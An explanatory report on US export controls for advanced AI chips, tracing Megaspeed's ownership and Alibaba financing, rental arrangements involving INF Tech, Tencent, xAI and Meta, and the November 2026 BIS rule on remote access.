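An applicant must also list the intended remote end users that will rent the chips through infrastructure as a service if they are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The US supplier probably doesn't know who these users are, so it has to get their names from the company receiving the chips or from someone else involved in the sale.

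The company receiving the chips must have know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep out Entity List companies, military users and certain other barred parties, and the supplier must send BIS a description of them. If the receiving company or one of its customers rents out the chips, the supplier must also verify that it won't pass on the weights of models trained on them to users not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. This partly covers a company that trains a model on commission for a client that never logs in.

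These requirements give BIS the names of users who would not turn up in a search of the buyer's shareholders. But the list covers only intended users. If one of the receiving company's customers is a reseller, someone has to get that reseller's customer list too. The list also leaves out users in most of the other embargoed countries, and it might not include a company that had moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore.

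BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 hours of extra paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate can hardly include the time needed to trace the ultimate parent of every remote user.

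## Who owns Megaspeed, and who uses its chips

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and rented computing power to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. On paper, one Singaporean owns a Singapore holding company that owns all of Megaspeed, so an exporter applying the ultimate-parent test to those records would find no Chinese company at the top. The United States has been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and Singapore has been investigating since February 2025 whether it made false declarations about servers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and neither country has charged it.

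### The ownership record

Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International and was a subsidiary of the Chinese gaming group 7Road until 2023. Business filings cited in *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), a Reuters explainer published by Khaleej Times, show that only its name and owners changed that year. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which relays a New York Times investigation, incorrectly dates the company's origin to 2023.

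The company's shares changed hands twice in 2023. 7Road sold the company in March, and the new shareholder listed in corporate records was Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company, according to The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business* (2026). Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a businesswoman who had dealt with 7Road since at least 2019, when it agreed to buy a gaming business from her and one of her companies for one billion yuan. She joined the board on March 6, and the company took the name Megaspeed the next day.

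The second buyer was Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023. The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* dates the sale to November 10, 2023. Huang left Megaspeed's board that month, and Tan Yong Pong, the Singaporean who owns all of Swiftdata, joined it. On November 14, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as an Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status for companies that provide compute using Nvidia equipment.

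The sale came a week before BIS's ultimate-parent test took effect. The timing is weak evidence that the test prompted the sale, because 7Road had given up its shares eight months earlier.

Reports differ on who has held the shares. The Business Times describes Huang Le Limited as Alice Huang's company, and the name supports this, but the British Virgin Islands does not open its ownership records to the general public. Singapore's company records list Swiftdata as the holder of all 10 million Megaspeed shares, according to The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* contradicts those records by calling Alice Huang the controlling shareholder as of November 2026, but it gives no evidence for this and elsewhere calls her a former executive. CNA's description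 could be right only if Tan or Swiftdata held the shares on her behalf, and no public record shows that.

When The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, it found an interior design firm whose co-founder had worked there for more than four years and had never heard of Swiftdata. Tan is the sole director of both companies. In October 2025 a relative told the paper that Tan no longer lived at the address on file and was believed to be in China. These facts would give a bank reason to look beyond the shares for other people with control, though they don't prove that Tan is a nominee.

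It is also unclear who owns MSFusion, a company further down the group. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list MSFusion, a Malaysian company that later agreed to buy a data center site, as one of seven subsidiaries. The Standard's *Megaspeed* (2026), an AFP report, found that a Cayman Islands company owns it. MSFusion denies any "equity relationship" with Megaspeed. A sale after 2024 could explain the difference, but MSFusion still shares a director with Megaspeed, and a company secretary and an address with Megaspeed's Malaysian companies.

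### Singapore's register of controllers

Anyone can buy details of a Singapore company's shareholders and directors from the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), the company registrar. Reporters found Swiftdata and Tan through these records. Since 2017, the Companies Act has also required most companies to keep a register of controllers, which covers people with power over the company as well as those with shares. Since 2020, companies have had to file the same information with ACRA.

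A person or company is a controller under the Act on either of two grounds:

- a significant interest, meaning more than 25 percent of the shares or voting power
- significant control, meaning the right to appoint or remove directors who hold most of the board's votes, more than 25 percent of the votes on shareholder decisions, or significant influence or control over the company, whether by right or in practice

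The last kind of control is the most relevant to Megaspeed, since it can cover someone who owns no shares at all.

A company can generally stop tracing its owners when it reaches a Singapore company that keeps its own register. Megaspeed could therefore list Swiftdata, and Swiftdata could list Tan. ACRA can easily put the two entries together, but a chip supplier can't, because only public authorities may search the register. A supplier can ask Megaspeed who its controllers are, but it then relies on Megaspeed's answer.

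Singapore has separate rules for nominees. Since 2017, nominee directors have had to tell their companies whom they act for, and nominee shareholders have had to do the same since October 2022. Since June 2025, companies have also had to file this information with ACRA. The public can see that someone is a nominee but not who is behind them. A supplier can treat a declared nominee as a reason to ask questions, but an undeclared one looks like any other owner.

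If a company has no controller or can't identify one, it must record its chief executive and the directors with executive control. This fallback would not have applied to Megaspeed, because a search based on shares would end with Tan, the single owner on file. Applying the fallback might have put a more useful name on record. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has described Alice Huang as Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers even after she left the board. If five people had each owned 20 percent of Megaspeed and none had controlled it, the company would have had to record Huang as chief executive.

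Whether Megaspeed recorded her as a controller is not public. The ministry may also have used the word in its everyday sense. A hired chief executive who simply does the job probably doesn't have "significant control". Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that the police gave Huang a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore because they assessed that she had provided inaccurate information to downplay her role in Megaspeed. This is the strongest official evidence that the company's list of directors did not accurately show who ran it. However, it is a police assessment, not a court judgment, and it doesn't concern who owned the shares.

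*Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Monitorul de Galati, relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Li Ming, a Chinese associate of Huang's, influenced major decisions at Megaspeed. Li faces a fraud charge in Singapore for allegedly making a false statement about who would use some servers. Prosecutors say Li named a company called Luxuriate Your Life as the end user, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. The charges do not mention Megaspeed.

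### Who paid for the chips

Tan's shares represent very little of the money in Megaspeed. At the end of 2023 the company had assets of $32.9 million and liabilities of $22.9 million, which left $10 million in equity. A year later its assets and liabilities had each grown to almost $3 billion, so it had bought almost everything with money it owed to others. It lost $20 million in 2024 on revenue of $294 million, which would have eliminated the $10 million in equity unless the owner had put in more money.

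The purchases continued in 2025. Bloomberg calculated that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to The Straits Times. Much of it went to Speedmatrix, a wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary that had about $2.1 billion in assets at the end of 2024.

Some of the money came from Alibaba. The Business Times reports that Megaspeed agreed in January 2024 to rent computing power to an Alibaba unit. Alibaba made a payment under the agreement in June, and Megaspeed's subsidiaries began importing Nvidia chips the same month. Business Today's *Alibaba funding, Singapore base, $4 billion Nvidia chips*, which draws on CNN's reporting, also describes Alibaba funding in Megaspeed's corporate records. It does not give the amount or indicate whether Alibaba received shares or control.

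Later reports identified the Alibaba unit as Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in the report CNA published, that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to rent capacity in Southeast Asia. The payments went to Megaspeed "and other companies", so Megaspeed's share is unknown. The short-seller Culper Research had alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, but corporate records have since confirmed that Apex and Speedmatrix had a financial arrangement.

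Internal Megaspeed documents give the best view of the sums involved. Head Topics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts*, a rewrite of a Reuters report, describes 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The approvals include customer deposits and loans as well as equipment orders, so the $13.3 billion total may count both a customer's payment and the machines it paid for. This makes the total hard to compare with the value of the imports.

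Two entries involving Apex are more informative: a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system. If the order reflects what the machines cost and the systems were similar, Apex's deposit would have covered the full price of the 615 systems. Megaspeed would then have been buying chips with its customer's money and renting them to that customer.

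The documents also record purchases from Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to the listed Chinese company Inspur. Because Aivres is a US company, the Affiliates Rule would not cover it even if the rule were in force.

### Whether a customer's money amounts to control

Apex owns no shares in Megaspeed, according to public records, so a test based on shareholding would exclude it however much it paid, though a test based on control in practice might include it. Speedmatrix pledged assets to Apex in an agreement dated June 18, 2024, that was still active in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). Apex has a claim on those assets if Speedmatrix fails to meet certain obligations.

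The arrangement may be innocent. Reuters' source called such prepayments common between data center companies and their customers. A young company with $10 million of its own can't buy billions of dollars' worth of chips without outside money, and a customer that pays early needs protection in case the capacity never arrives. Having that protection doesn't by itself give the customer control of the company.

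The case for treating Apex as more than a customer depends on how much of Megaspeed's money and business came from Apex. A provider that gets most of its funds from one customer, and might have to refund them, would find it hard to refuse that customer. Even if Tan could vote all the shares, Apex could have more say over the chips. But this is commercial pressure, and company law doesn't usually treat a dependent supplier as belonging to its biggest customer.

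The reports disagree on what Speedmatrix pledged, which affects how much control the lender could gain. The Straits Times describes a pledge of specified IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights, while the Financial Times, as CNA relays it, describes a pledge of the entire business. A claim on particular machines mainly protects the lender's money. In Malaysia, as in other common-law countries, a claim on a whole business often also lets the lender appoint someone to run it, but only after a default.

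The contracts themselves would settle more of this than any ownership register. An investigator would want to know whether Apex could:

- stop Speedmatrix from renting to anyone else
- approve its budget, its borrowing or its choice of managers
- take over the running of the machines if service was poor
- demand its deposit back at short notice

A veto over managers and budgets would look much more like control than an ordinary refund clause for late delivery would. Such a veto might make Apex a controller under Singapore's "significant influence" test or the EU's rules on beneficial owners. Malaysia's public filings show that the pledge exists but not how much it secures.

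Export controls would also limit what Apex could do with the pledge. Apex's ultimate holding company is Alibaba Group Holding, which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but heads a Chinese group. Taking possession of the chips in Malaysia would probably count as a transfer to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent and need a US license, which BIS normally refuses. The pledge might therefore be worth more to Apex as a bargaining tool, or as a right to sale proceeds, than as a way to get the chips.

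### Where the chips are and who uses them

The allegations against Megaspeed mix smuggling chips into China, which was illegal, with renting out chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company, which Washington had historically allowed, as The Business Times notes. The Alibaba contracts are evidence of rental, but not evidence that any chip went to China.

The evidence on shipments is mixed. Nvidia repeatedly said its visits had found the chips where they were supposed to be. In November 2025, Bloomberg compared trade records with the numbers Nvidia had given the US government and found that Megaspeed's subsidiaries had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia had seen in their data centers. Nvidia then visited separate Megaspeed warehouses and confirmed that they held boards of the type with the biggest discrepancy. It wouldn't say how many, so those boards may account for all of the gap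 or only a little of it.

Bloomberg has also reported a more serious allegation, based on filings with Chinese regulators, that Chinese companies linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed installed smuggled Nvidia chips at a data center in Shanghai. Megaspeed had used an image of that project in an investor presentation to depict its own largest data center. No court or government agency has publicly confirmed the report.

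Megaspeed's trade with VFO, a Hong Kong company with ties to Huang, complicates any count of Megaspeed's equipment. VFO supplied networking equipment and computer components. Trade data has 90 entries for sales from VFO to Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary and 13 for equipment sent from the subsidiary to VFO. In April 2025, Huang transferred her VFO shares to another British Virgin Islands company, whose owner is unknown. That company has the same address as Huang Le Limited, but many unrelated companies also use the address, so it is weak evidence of a connection.

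Serial numbers and customs records could establish where the chips are. On November 12, 2026, Megaspeed announced that a US law firm would take a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance with export controls. A complete census would help test the smuggling allegation but wouldn't show who had been using the chips.

An investigator would need customer contracts and access logs to identify who used Megaspeed's chips. The internal documents that Reuters reviewed don't show who the end users were, whether Chinese companies logged in remotely, or that any hardware reached China. Even Megaspeed's logs might not be enough. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so it could have used the capacity for its own models or rented it to its customers, and Megaspeed might have seen only Alibaba's account in either case.

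### Nvidia's assurance about the shareholders

On October 7, 2025, Nvidia told reporters that a company based outside China wholly owned and operated Megaspeed, with "no China shareholders". The ownership claim agrees with the public records. But a share register can't establish who operated the company, and Singapore's account of Huang's role makes Nvidia's claim about that look incomplete at best. Nvidia also didn't address the Alibaba money, which it had reason to know about. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), later testified that Nvidia had considered Alibaba's commitments as a customer when it vetted Megaspeed.

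Nvidia had put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list four months before making that statement. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia did this after a site visit where Megaspeed's staff seemed not to want Nvidia to look in some of the boxes. In public, Nvidia said only that the US government had not asked it to restrict Megaspeed.

The block did not stop deliveries. In November 2025, Speedmatrix imported 17,544 Blackwell chips in shipments from one of Nvidia's hardware assembly partners. Nvidia's general counsel indicated in testimony that the company may not have told such partners about the block. Nvidia had already identified the customer it was worried about, but the chips were still delivered because another company made the sale.

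### The inquiries in December 2026

The US investigation is now criminal and led by the Justice Department. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarizes a joint statement of November 16 in which the Justice and Commerce departments described the investigation's history. Investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June they inspected the company with Singapore's police and interviewed Alice Huang. In the statement, the departments announced no charges and did not specify which rules Megaspeed might have broken.

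On November 23, BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four related companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS can make this judgment about risk without proving that any diversion took place. Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

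BIS had to name each company because it had suspended the Affiliates Rule. The rule would have automatically covered Megaspeed's wholly owned Australian subsidiary, which was not among the seven. But no version of the rule would have connected Apex to Megaspeed, since neither owns the other.

Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. The police want to know whether servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia then went elsewhere. They have repeatedly asked for US help in getting information from the server maker Supermicro and say they have received little.

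Malaysia's trade ministry is also working with customs officers to find out whether Speedmatrix's chips left the country. Companies don't need a permit to bring AI chips into Malaysia, but since July 2025 they have needed one to export high-performance US chips. The ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that its visits to data centers were routine monitoring, according to *MITI*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET.

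All three governments can find out who owns Megaspeed's shares. But on November 24, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was still talking to the Americans to establish where the end users were, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit*.

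## Leases in which the user of the chips owns none of them

Apex may have paid for much of Megaspeed's hardware without owning a share of the company. Other AI developers also rely on chips they don't own. Chinese companies rent them from providers elsewhere in Asia, and some American ones rent from investors who buy the chips for them. The provider's shareholders may have little say over what the chips compute, so the terms of the lease matter more than who owns the provider.

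### INF Tech's servers in Jakarta

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced 32 racks of Nvidia servers from California to Jakarta, for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, 2,304 in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, the California server maker that also supplied Megaspeed. Aivres sold the finished racks to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, or about $3.1 million each. That is fairly close to the $3.45 million per system in Megaspeed's records, so the reported figures are plausible. They cover only the hardware, not INF's rent.

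Tom's Hardware places the servers at Indosat's own site in Jakarta as of October 2025. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that they ended up in China, which appears to be a mistake.

Fudzilla reports that Indosat bought the racks in mid-2024, only after Aivres had lined up INF as a customer for Indosat. Aivres therefore knew who would use the chips, which a server maker often doesn't.

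INF's founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware reports that the university had representatives in the negotiations, while PC Gamer says they were Qi's representatives. Only INF signed the contract, so if Fudan's researchers also use the servers, Indosat's customer file might not show it. A search for INF's human owners could also be misleading, because it might identify an American citizen even though the company is run from Shanghai.

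Inspur, the Chinese server company that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer. *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, a New York Times investigation that The Indian Express republished in September 2026, describes Aivres as Inspur's US subsidiary. One analyst told the Times that the two companies share employees and offices. The Affiliates Rule excludes US companies like Aivres in either case, and Inspur's stake in the seller shows who may profit from the sale but not who uses the chips.

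Nvidia told the Journal that its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products. INF said that it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers go through the same regulation. Aivres did not respond.

Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US rules. On the reported facts, it was lawful when made, because neither INF nor Indosat was on the Entity List and US law did not directly regulate remote access. This conclusion partly depends on INF's statement about military research, given BIS's warning about training models for military uses. If BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, the shipment itself would have required a license. Thea Kendler, a Biden-era export control official who is now a partner at Mayer Brown, which published *How a Chinese AI Company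 Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025), told the Journal that the rule would have let the government examine the customers.

Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong together own 65.6 percent of Indosat, and the Indonesian government owns 9.6 percent, according to Fortune (2026). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Aivres would have needed a license if CK Hutchison were Indosat's ultimate parent. Ooredoo includes Indosat in its consolidated accounts, which suggests that the ultimate parent is in Qatar. But BIS hasn't defined "ultimate parent", so it is unclear how much the accounts matter.

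Indosat and Aivres both expanded in this business. Indosat, Nvidia and Nokia are part of Zankore, a new AI compute company. In August 2026 Ooredoo agreed to put about $800 million into Zankore for a 49 percent stake, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The Times found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and that federal officials had begun looking into its business. *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, relaying another Journal report, describes a much larger version of the Jakarta arrangement. Aivres supplies Aolani Cloud, which plans to deploy about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent.

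New shipments have since become harder, though this does not remove the racks already in Jakarta. BIS's November 2026 rule added a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia. A week later, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand (The Jakarta Post, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, 2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

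### Tencent's contracts with Datasection

Datasection is a Tokyo-listed company that moved from marketing software into AI data centers. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that its main customer was the Chinese technology group Tencent. According to Wccftech, the newspaper put the contracts at more than $1.2 billion, for a large part of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips. In its filings, Datasection calls the customer only "one of the world's largest cloud service providers", but it gives enough detail to check the figures.

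| Order | Chips | Price | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, July 2025 | 5,000 B200s that Datasection agreed to buy | $135.3 million a year for three years | Full operation delayed |
| Extra capacity, September 2025 | Servers belonging to another, unnamed company | $25.8 million a month, later about $33.2 million | Datasection withdrew |
| Sydney, October 2025 | 10,000 B200s, later changed to B300s | $266 million a year for three years, later $297 million a year plus a $74 million setup fee | Full operation delayed |

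The first order is worth $406 million over three years, according to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025). The Sydney contract was originally worth $800 million, so the two add up to the Financial Times' figure. The revised Sydney terms, in Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025), raised the total to about $1.37 billion. Datasection can extend both contracts by two years. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a Russian summary of the Financial Times report, gives the Sydney contract a five-year term before any extension, which contradicts Datasection's filing.

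ServerNews also reports that Tencent was already using the chips near Osaka, which is hard to reconcile with later filings. Datasection's *固定資産（NVIDIA 製 B300 を搭載した GPU サーバー）の取得に関するお知らせ* (2026), a notice about buying servers, says Datasection moved the Japanese site from Osaka to Inzai, near Tokyo, because the customer wanted data to travel faster. Datasection expected to start operating there in stages between May and July 2026. In the meantime, the customer was using the unnamed company's servers, which Datasection had arranged because the customer wanted capacity sooner.

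All three orders went through NowNaw Japan, a private Tokyo company with share capital of 10 million yen (roughly $62,000). Datasection bought the extra capacity through Inno Japan, a company that NowNaw had set up, and sold it to the customer through NowNaw itself. In August 2026 Datasection agreed to end its part in that order, retroactively to April 1, in return for $35 million from NowNaw, according to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026).

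The companies based this fee on the gross profit Datasection expected over the remaining 18 months. At $33.2 million a month, revenue over that period would have been about $598 million, so Datasection was a reseller here with a thin expected margin of around 6 percent. The payment also suggests that NowNaw expected to keep serving the customer without Datasection.

The 25 percent test would easily identify NowNaw's beneficial owner, but it misses Tencent. Reika Omi owned 90 percent of NowNaw in 2025, and Yuki Azuma owned 90 percent by August 2026. The change of owner had no obvious effect on who used the chips, and Datasection states in its filings that the customer has no shareholding or personnel ties with it.

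Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would neither confirm nor deny that Tencent was a customer, according to Asianet Newsable. Nvidia replied that the export rules allow such clouds by design. MEXC reports that Tencent told the Financial Times its use of cloud services was "both transparent and legal". Datasection said Nvidia and the US Commerce Department had approved its use of the chips.

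On the reported facts, this arrangement was also lawful when made. The company acquiring the chips was Japanese, so the headquarters test didn't restrict the sale, and Tencent only rented access. OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reaches the same conclusion. The parties seem to have expected that the law might change, because Datasection can cancel the arrangement if US rules on China tighten.

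### xAI's rented chips and Meta's rented buildings

Similar arrangements exist within the United States, mainly to raise money. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that Elon Musk's AI company xAI was arranging up to $20 billion through a separate company that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for a data center in Memphis. About $7.5 billion would come from shareholders, including as much as $2 billion from Nvidia, and the rest from lenders.

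In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that it had led $3.5 billion of financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, an investment vehicle. The vehicle was buying $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia GB200 chips, and leasing it to an xAI subsidiary under a triple-net lease, in which the tenant normally pays for upkeep, insurance and taxes as well as rent.

The investment firm Valor Equity Partners manages the vehicle, so an ownership search would lead to Valor and the investors. They bear much of the financial risk, but xAI runs its own models on the chips. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, the user of the chips got a new parent company, but the vehicle's share register did not need to change.

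At Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, by contrast, Meta supplies the AI chips separately. Meta announced in October 2025 that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80 percent of a joint venture to develop the campus and that Meta would keep 20 percent. The development cost of about $27 billion covers the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections, but not the chips.

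Meta will lease the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. It has also guaranteed part of the property's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to pay the venture up to a cap.

If the leases ended, Valor's vehicle could rent its chips to another developer, but Blue Owl's venture would have buildings without Meta's chips in them. A regulator would be wrong to treat Blue Owl as the owner of Hyperion's computing power, or to treat Valor as the user of the chips that xAI leases.

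### How accountants test for control

Accountants have a test for companies whose shareholders don't necessarily control them. US accounting rules call such a company a variable interest entity. It may have too little shareholder money to support itself, for example, or its shareholders may lack the power to direct its main activities. Another company must include the entity in its own consolidated accounts if it meets both of these conditions:

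- It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance.
- It has to absorb losses, or has a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

Neither condition requires a minimum shareholding. A company can meet both through leases, guarantees and management contracts without owning any shares, and can fail the test with an 80 percent stake if it has no power. Under the EU's 25 percent test, by contrast, ownership alone is enough, and the search for owners continues until it reaches a human being.

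Meta's 20 percent stake in the venture is below the EU's 25 percent threshold. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, but the EU's control rule wouldn't make him a beneficial owner of the venture on that basis, because Meta's stake is too small. The accounting test would count Meta's stake, guarantee and lease, so Meta probably meets the second condition. Meta nevertheless concluded that it lacks the power to direct the venture's main activities, so it does not consolidate the venture. That conclusion is debatable, since Meta manages the construction and the property and is the only tenant.

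The first condition is also a poor guide to who decides what the chips compute. The financial results of a vehicle like Valor's depend on buying the chips at a good price, collecting the rent, and later selling the chips or leasing them to someone else. Under a fixed rent, xAI pays the same whether it trains a model or leaves the machines idle. It could therefore decide everything the chips compute without having the kind of power the accounting test requires.

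Regulation W, the Federal Reserve's rule on a bank's dealings with its affiliates, presumes that a company controls any company it consolidates under US accounting rules, according to a legal alert on Mondaq. The alert also warns that votes or board seats can amount to control even without consolidation.

A similar presumption could help BIS apply its ultimate-parent test. It would identify Ooredoo as Indosat's parent, and an exporter could check this in published accounts. It would be much less useful for private companies such as NowNaw, which may not publish accounts. It also wouldn't identify Tencent or INF, since neither is known to have a reason to consolidate its supplier.

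The accounting rules on leases come closer to identifying the user. They treat a contract as a lease if the customer gets substantially all the economic benefit from using a particular asset and can decide how and for what purpose it is used. INF's contract for the racks in Jakarta could meet this test if Indosat can't substitute other machines. An ordinary cloud rental usually doesn't, because the provider can move the customer's work from one machine to another. But a customer's accounts normally combine its leases into a few totals, so an investigator would still need the contract to identify the chips.

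### Lease terms that carry control

Lease terms can give a tenant power over the chips, power over the company that owns them, or both. Exclusive use mainly gives power over the chips. In Sydney, the customer is paying Datasection to set up a cluster that only the customer will use. If the customer also decides what to run, it has nearly all the practical benefit of owning the machines, but no say over Datasection's board or its other data centers.

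A tenant's power over a provider depends more on its share of the provider's total capacity than on its share of any one cluster. A tenant with all of one cluster may be a minor customer of a large cloud company, while a tenant with most of a small company's capacity can put it out of business by leaving. Nvidia has started requiring partners to sell 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese clients, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. This should reduce a provider's dependence on Chinese tenants, but if Nvidia measures the share across the provider's whole business, a Chinese tenant could still have a cluster to itself.

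A long lease can strengthen either kind of power, but it matters who can end or extend it. Datasection holds the option to extend its contracts, so its customer can't count on keeping the chips after three years. Meta can decide whether to stay at Hyperion after four years, but its guarantee makes leaving more expensive, so its real commitment may be longer than the lease term.

Prepayment may have given Apex influence over Megaspeed, but it can also put the tenant at risk. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, Tencent agreed in October 2026 to pay Oracle about $7 billion to use around 100,000 AI chips in Southeast Asia for five years, with 30 percent (about $2.1 billion) up front. The lease was legal under the rules at the time.

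Oracle ended its contract with Tencent the next month after US officials raised concerns about it, according to The Insider's Russian summary of Financial Times reporting. Tencent could have chosen what 100,000 chips computed, but it couldn't make Oracle keep them available. Oracle was large enough to afford losing a customer paying $7 billion.

Meta's guarantee exposes it to a fall in Hyperion's value, which is one reason to look beyond its 20 percent stake. But a guarantor that never uses the site, such as a bank or a chipmaker, may have as much money at risk without deciding anything about the computing. An investigator should therefore treat a guarantee as a reason to read the rest of the contract, not as proof of control.

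Administrator access is better evidence of who controls the chips from day to day. A tenant that can install its own system, create accounts and keep the provider out decides what runs. Intermediaries may also have this access. NowNaw does part of the operation and maintenance work for Datasection's data centers and is developing TAIZA, the software Datasection uses to manage large clusters. NowNaw therefore does much more than pass on contracts, although the filings don't show whether its staff can see or stop a customer's work.

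When a lease allows sub-leasing, the tenant and the user of the chips can be different parties. Like Alibaba, Tencent sells cloud services and could pass rented capacity on to its own customers. It would also have a financial reason to do so. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in August 2026 that the company could sell its existing orders for over 30 percent more than it had paid a few months earlier. A provider that wants to know who uses its chips could require tenants to get its consent before any sub-lease and to name each new user.

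## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

A lease can require a tenant to name everyone it sub-leases chips to, but a provider has little reason to insist on this unless the sub-tenants' identities have legal consequences. For large amounts of compute, they do under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center that gives covered-country companies more than a set amount of computing power. Renting that computing power is enough to trigger the requirement, even if the companies own no part of the data center.

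BIS released the text on November 15 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual attribution as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

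### When section 744.24 requires a license

The main requirement is in a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A company needs a license when all of these are true:

1. It exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country an advanced AI chip, a server that contains one, or related software or technology.
2. It knows that the item is going to a data center that provides, or will provide, remote access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined total processing performance of a group of chips.
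3. That access is to or for covered-country companies.

The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close US ally. "Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability, as elsewhere in export law. Exporters can't use the usual license exceptions, but BIS reviews applications case by case rather than presuming it will refuse them. BIS can also notify a company that a particular shipment needs a license because of the risk that the chips will end up in such a data center.

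US export rules often ignore a small share of American content in a foreign-made product. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that companies can't rely on this allowance if they have reason to know someone will use the finished product in a way the section restricts. In that case, a server maker can't avoid the requirement by building US chips into a mostly foreign machine.

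### The threshold in chips

BIS calculates a chip's TPP from the manufacturer's performance figures:

*TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of each operation*

An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The exact figure that National Law Review uses is 15,832, and dividing 12 million by it gives 757.96. A data center therefore crosses the threshold when it gives covered-country companies access to 758 H100s. It takes fewer of the newer chips:

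| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
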